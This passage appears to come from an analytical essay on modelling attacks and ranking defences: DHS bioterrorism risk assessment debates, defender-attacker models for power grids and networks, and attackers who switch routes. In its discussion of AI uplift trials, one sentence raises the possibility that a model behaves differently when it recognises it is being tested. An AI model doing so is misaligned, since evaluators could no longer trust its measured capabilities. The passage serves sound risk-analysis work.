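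But sensitivity analysis only tests what the analyst put in the graph. In the five-point graph, blocking the line from node 3 reduces the attacker's chance to zero whatever probabilities the analyst gives the five known lines. This result would look stable but could still be wrong if the graph is missing a line.

Backtesting, which means running a model on past conditions and comparing its predictions with what happened, could catch errors in models of common crimes such as phishing and ransomware. But even for common crimes, estimates of losses differ widely. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion worldwide estimate that Anterola and colleagues use. The two figures cover different places and kinds of cost, so a model that matched one would appear to fail against the other. A good match for ordinary fraud would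 also be little evidence that a model is accurate for attacks on a scale that has never occurred.

For those attacks, researchers can test individual parts of a graph. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's estimates with controlled experiments, such as trials in which novice hackers attempt a task with or without AI. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams planning biological attacks produced about equally viable plans with or without the AI models of the time. In Anthropic's own trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores on a written protocol by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, while evaluators judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful.

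These results can correct an estimate for one step or for planning. They are too imprecise to rank safeguards on their own, because Anthropic's trials were small and came without confidence intervals, and a model may have performed differently if it recognised the test. They also can't reveal a route that the experimenters didn't think to include.

Comparing several models can reveal a route that one team missed, provided that the teams draw their graphs separately. Before the seven teams at the ammonia plant agreed on a common list, each identified hazards by its own method. Their lists differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. This is encouraging, but engineers had designed and documented the plant, and the teams could ask its staff questions. Researchers who study catastrophic misuse have no such documents, and comparing their lists would not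 reveal a route that none of them had imagined.

Comparison also helps expose overconfidence. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which individual teams gave error ranges much narrower than the differences between the teams' answers. A defender who had seen only one team's range would have thought the answer much more certain than it was.

Jackson and colleagues would go further and average the models, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. They describe a method that weights each model by how well it predicts. Weather forecasters can calculate these weights because they learn every day whether it rained. Without past catastrophes to test the models against, analysts would have to choose the weights by judgement, which would bring back much of the uncertainty they hoped to average out.

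Comparing graphs also requires people to share them, but a detailed graph of a biological attack could help an attacker. The workshop's participants favoured publishing general findings and giving detailed scenarios and estimates only to trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure may often be more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. The structure is also what reviewers need to find missing routes.

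## Infrastructure attacks and opponents who adapt

Even a graph that includes every route can mislead a defender who treats the attacker's choice of route as fixed. Suppose an attack on a region's power station would do $100 million of damage and an attack on its waterworks $80 million. Experts judge that attackers would choose the power station 75% of the time, so the average attack would do $95 million of damage. If guards make the power station impossible to damage and the defender keeps using the experts' 75% estimate, the calculated average falls to $20 million. But an attacker who sees the guards will go to the waterworks and do $80 million of damage, so the guards prevent $15 million of damage rather than $75 million.

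Analysts have argued for about two decades over how to include this reaction in their calculations. The most public argument was about a US government assessment of bioterrorism. One of the main critics had already helped develop an alternative method for power grids and other infrastructure.

### An event tree with fixed odds

In 2004, President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons to guide biodefence spending. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose probabilistic risk analysis, a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactors, and finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006.

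The assessment covered the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. DHS used an event tree that followed an attack through 18 stages, and specialists estimated the probability that the attacker or the government would take each option at each stage. DHS combined these probabilities with estimates of the harm and sorted the agents into groups by risk. It wanted officials to use the groups to find gaps in the country's defences and shift money between programmes.

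DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In its final report in 2008, the council's committee objected mainly that DHS had treated attackers' decisions as matters of chance, as analysts do with natural disasters. The committee concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would instead describe what the attacker wants and can see, then calculate which attack he would choose against each possible defence.

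The committee also found errors in the mathematics. For each probability, specialists had to supply a range of possible values, although the average would have given the same result. DHS reported only relative risks, without the figure it had divided them by, so readers could not tell how large any risk was. The committee unanimously advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) presented the criticism in a professional journal.

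The committee asked DHS to explore models of intelligent attackers in addition to event trees, not as a replacement for them, and included examples. Brown, Carlyle and Wood were blunter in an appendix, *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, where they called fixed probabilities for attackers' decisions "an untenable paradigm".

### The case for estimating attack probabilities

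Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the DHS approach. They start from a common formula in which risk is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the harm it would do. They concede that the probability of an attack is the hardest of these to estimate, but note that governments already act on intelligence analysts' judgements about what enemies will do. Analysts usually express these judgements in words, which can be worse than numbers.

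Their example is a 1951 US intelligence estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". State Department officials took this to mean odds well below even. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had meant 65-35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

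Ezell and colleagues also argue that specialists can compare attacks even when they cannot give absolute probabilities. Few people could estimate the chance of nuclear terrorism in the next ten years, but many could judge whether a bomb that scatters radioactive material from a hospital is more likely than a nuclear explosion.

Ezell and colleagues agree that attackers adapt. They propose estimating the probabilities with existing defences, then estimating them again when the government adds a new defence. For example, equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles might make terrorists less interested in using such missiles. But Ezell and colleagues consider it "next to impossible" to find out whether terrorists know about a particular defence and have changed their plans because of it. They therefore recommend showing officials the new estimate beside the old one.

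Repeating the estimates works well for one new defence at a time. It becomes laborious when an official has to choose among several, because attackers may react differently to each combination. With five possible defences, specialists would have to reconsider the attackers' choices for 31 combinations.

### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even careful estimates can lead to the wrong defence. Gerald Brown had also co-written the appendix to the council's report.

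An assessment can become wrong if the attacker learns what it contains. Suppose that specialists rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because he expects defences there and the bottom two because they would probably fail, so he chooses the middle one instead of either attack ranked most likely. Another attacker, unsure of his own abilities, might try whichever attack the specialists think has the best chance of success. A random ranking would then predict his choice as well as an expert one.

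Secrecy doesn't remove the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In an invented example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and both sides know this. Without any defense, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which cuts the toll from that plan to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the toll from either plan to 200,000.

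An attacker who knows only these odds will choose plan B. But he may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work, and if he learns that both would, he chooses A. Brown and Cox calculate the lives saved by two of the defences when he can investigate only plan B. The table gives expected deaths for all the defences, calculated from the same assumptions.

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B will work | Attacker learns whether A and B will work |
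|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Everything on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who estimates the attacker's choice from the known odds spends the whole budget on B. This is the best decision if the attacker learns nothing more, and the wrong one in the other two cases. Brown and Cox recommend robust decisions, which limit the worst expected loss when the defender cannot tell which case applies. Here the robust decision is to split the budget, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000 in all three cases. If the attacker learns nothing more, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than spending it all on B.

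The example doesn't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that he may then call off the attack. He does attack less often, but he also avoids plans that would fail, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when he learns nothing.

Records of past attacks can mislead a defender in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent this one, in which the defender sees only the bottom row:

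| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender concludes that attack A is four times as dangerous as attack B and strengthens the defences against it. Attackers then switch to B, which works better for both groups, and their success rate roughly doubles. A had looked more dangerous only because the elite attackers preferred it.

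Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations that his team had already described. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that he had not refuted any of their examples. They added that asking analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be worse than useless when terrorists know things the analysts don't.

The examples prove that fixed probabilities can produce the wrong defence, but their numbers are invented, so they cannot show how often this happens. Robust decisions also require someone to judge what the attacker might be able to learn.

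Later models combine parts of both approaches. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) announced one by Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley of the US Military Academy, published in 2010. In their model the government invests in defences, the attacker chooses an attack, and the government responds. The model calculates the attacker's choices and uses probabilities for what neither side fully controls: whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. They demonstrated the model with made-up data, so the results don't rank real safeguards.

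Standard game theory assumes that each side knows the other's aims and odds. Adversarial risk analysis combines game theory with risk analysis but drops that assumption, according to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*. The defender instead assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and know, and uses them to calculate the attacker's likely choice.

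### Defender, attacker and operator

Analysts can calculate much of the harm from an infrastructure attack because engineers already have models of how power grids and pipelines work. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, used such models to choose defences against an intelligent attacker.

They begin by criticising a common use of fault trees. Engineers often call a power grid robust if it can survive the loss of any single component, or if the combinations of failures that would disable it are very unlikely. These tests are reasonable for accidents, but an attacker can deliberately cause a combination that would almost never happen by chance.

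Their fullest model has three moves. The defender protects some components, the attacker sees this and disables some of the others, and the operator then runs what is left as well as possible, for example by sending electricity along other lines. In mathematical form, the defender solves

min (defences) max (attacks) min (operating plans) of the cost of running the system,

where the cost includes the harm to customers who lose their supply. Reading from the right, the operator finds the cheapest way to run a damaged system, the attacker looks for the damage that makes even this as expensive as possible, and the defender picks the protection that leaves the attacker's best result as small as possible. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other sees the move before responding.

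The model assumes that the attacker has complete information and always does as much damage as its resources allow. Brown and colleagues call this prudent, because an attacker who knows less cannot do more damage. The defender still has to guess how many components the attacker could hit at once, so they suggest repeating the calculation for a range of numbers.

To solve a small version of the model, a computer starts with one defence, finds the worst attack against it and adds that attack to a list. It then finds the defence that minimises the worst damage from any attack on the list, and adds the worst attack against that defence. It repeats this until the new attack does no more damage than the worst one already on the list. In 2006 the researchers could not yet do this for a full-scale power grid.

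They tested the method on a standard imaginary grid with 69 power lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight.

| Defence | Cost of the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,000 |
| Protect the four lines the attacker would cut if there were no defence, then choose the other four as well as possible | $538,000 |
| Best choice of eight lines | $421,000 |

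Protecting the attacker's four preferred target lines first leaves the worst attack almost 28% more costly than it would be under the best plan, which protects only two of them. The attacker then ignores the two unprotected lines, because attacking them did the most damage only in combination with the lines that are now protected.

The operator's move also brings in safeguards such as spare capacity and faster repairs. Like vaccines in a biological attack, these come too late to appear in a graph that ends with the attack. *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2015) defines resilience by how well the whole system works after the operator has adjusted to the loss of some components. A component then matters only to the extent that the operator cannot manage without it. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson,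 Brown and colleagues, 2011) had already applied the three-move model to a transport network.

### The best set and the ranked list

Officials often ask for a ranked list of safeguards because they don't know how much money they will have. They can then fund safeguards from the top of the list until the money runs out. Brown and colleagues describe how the US Army draws up such lists of assets to defend, based on how essential each asset is, how open it is to attack, how hard it would be to restore, and how likely it is to be attacked.

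A ranked list of safeguards works only if the best set of three contains the best set of two, which isn't always the case. Brown and colleagues write that the best sets of two successive sizes "may have nothing in common". In their example, a town that buys one bomb-disposal truck should put it in the centre, but a town that buys two should put one on either side of the centre.

The vault example can show the same thing for attack paths. Suppose nobody can guard the corridor, and the thief can still use any of the three entrances but now has four ways to open the vault. Two work 90% of the time and the other two work 10%. He has time for one attempt and uses the best method still available.

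| Safeguards the owner can afford | Best choice | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None makes a difference | 90% |
| 2 | Block the two good ways of opening the vault | 10% |
| 3 | Lock all three entrances | 0% |

The best set of three safeguards includes neither safeguard from the best pair. An owner who blocks the two good methods and later can afford a third safeguard can't get below 10%, and needs a fourth to stop the thief completely. Scoring the safeguards one at a time would not help either, because none of the seven prevents anything by itself.

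Brown, Carlyle and Wood's appendix contains an example in which a measure enters the best plan, drops out and returns as the budget grows. They invent three measures against bioterrorism that cost 2, 3 and 5 units, and estimate the expected damage from three kinds of attack under each combination that policy allows. The attacker sees the plan before he acts, and the government can then reduce some of the damage. Their assumptions lead to these plans:

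| Budget | Best plan | Worst expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Nothing | 10 |
| 2 | The measure that costs 2 | 9 |
| 3 or 4 | The measure that costs 3 | 6.5 |
| 5 or more | Both of these measures | 3.5 |

The cheapest measure is the best purchase with a budget of 2 units, is not in the best plan with 3, and is in it again with 5. The most expensive measure is never in the best plan. No fixed order of the three measures gives the best plan for every budget.

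A ranked list of safeguards is correct when each one's benefit doesn't depend on the others. If the odds of each attack are fixed, guarding the power station always prevents $75 million of damage and guarding the waterworks always prevents $20 million, so the power station goes first. If the attacker always does the most damage he can, guarding the waterworks prevents no damage until the power station is also guarded, and then it prevents $80 million. The order is the same in this example, but each safeguard's value changes as the defender adds others.

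Ranked lists can also be useful approximations. The greedy algorithm of Jha and colleagues in effect produces one, with a proven limit on its error. A list of assets scored by importance has no similar guarantee. Eisenberg and Alderson (2024), in *Operational Energy Vulnerability and Resilience*, label such lists "not recommended" as a starting point for military analysts studying energy supplies.

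For officials with uncertain budgets, Brown, Carlyle and Wood plot the worst expected damage against the money spent, calculating the best plan separately for each amount. The graph shows where extra money stops helping. It does not solve the problem of money that arrives in instalments, because the best plan for this year may be a poor start on next year's.

### Attackers who replan inside a network

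The same approach works for computer networks. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) combines it with simulated penetration testing, in which software searches a model of a network for ways to break in.

The defender chooses a set of fixes, such as software updates or firewall rules, within a budget. The software then changes the model to reflect them and plans the best attack from scratch, rather than assuming the attacker will try the old route and give up. The best fixes for that budget are those that leave the attacker with the lowest chance of success.

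Each attacker action has a cost and several possible results. In one example, an attempt to exploit a flaw succeeds 50% of the time, fails without consequences 49% of the time, and crashes the machine 1% of the time, which can block the attacker's route. A fix can have one cost for its first use and another for each later use, which suits software patches that many machines share.

The model takes some of its data from CVSS, so severity ratings become inputs to a calculation about whole attacks.

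Speicher and colleagues model a single exchange, in which the defender makes the fixes and the attacker responds. In practice, defenders may notice the intrusion and change the network again, and the intruder may then change plans. The researchers also assume that the attacker cannot alter the network.

### What it costs to change route

The worst-case models assume that an attacker knows which routes are open and can switch to any of them. Proponents of fixed estimates can reply that switching often takes attackers time or money, or makes them easier to detect, so a safeguard may be useful even when it leaves another route open.

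Suppose 100 groups would attack by a route that costs $50,000, and the next cheapest route costs $500,000, which only 30 of them can afford. Blocking the cheap route stops 70 groups. An analyst who held the groups' choices fixed would count all 100 as stopped, and one who assumed that switching routes cost nothing would count none. If the expensive route also gives the police a 20% chance of catching each group, 24 get through on average. The same block would stop fewer groups if AI made the second route cheaper.

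The model by Speicher and colleagues can represent this because its attacker has a limited budget. If the budget covers three exploits and the fixes leave only routes that need four, the attacker fails even though the network still contains open paths, so an incomplete cut stops him as well as a complete one would.

Defenders' response time can matter as much as money. Ngo assumes that the attacker takes the route that leaves defenders the least time to respond, and looks for decoy placements in Windows networks that make that time as long as possible. The decoys can help even if they don't close any path.

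Attackers can change route to avoid a safeguard only if they know about it. Brown and colleagues modelled an infiltrator who crosses a border by the route with the lowest chance of detection. With no improvements, that chance was 4%. Patrols, sensors, a helicopter and a checkpoint, all visible, raised it to 7%, and a second checkpoint raised it to 11%. One hidden set of sensors and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%, because the infiltrator kept to his old route. The researchers trust the comparison more than the exact percentages, and they expect infiltrators to learn about the hidden measures eventually. IFP's advice not to publish which DNA companies screen their orders also relies on attackers not knowing where the safeguards are.

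Whether rerouting counts as a failure also depends on who pays for the safeguard. A company that protects its own network has spent its money well if the attacker moves to another company, but a government trying to prevent any mass-casualty attack has gained nothing if the attack happens elsewhere.

None of these papers measures how often real attackers change route or what they lose by doing so. Analysts can still follow Ezell and colleagues' advice to show officials two estimates, in this case what a safeguard achieves if attackers don't react at all and what it achieves if they switch freely. If one safeguard does better than another in both estimates, it will also do better when some attackers switch freely and the rest don't react, whatever the proportions. If the order reverses between the two estimates, the choice depends on how many attackers would switch, and officials need to find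 that out before they spend money.
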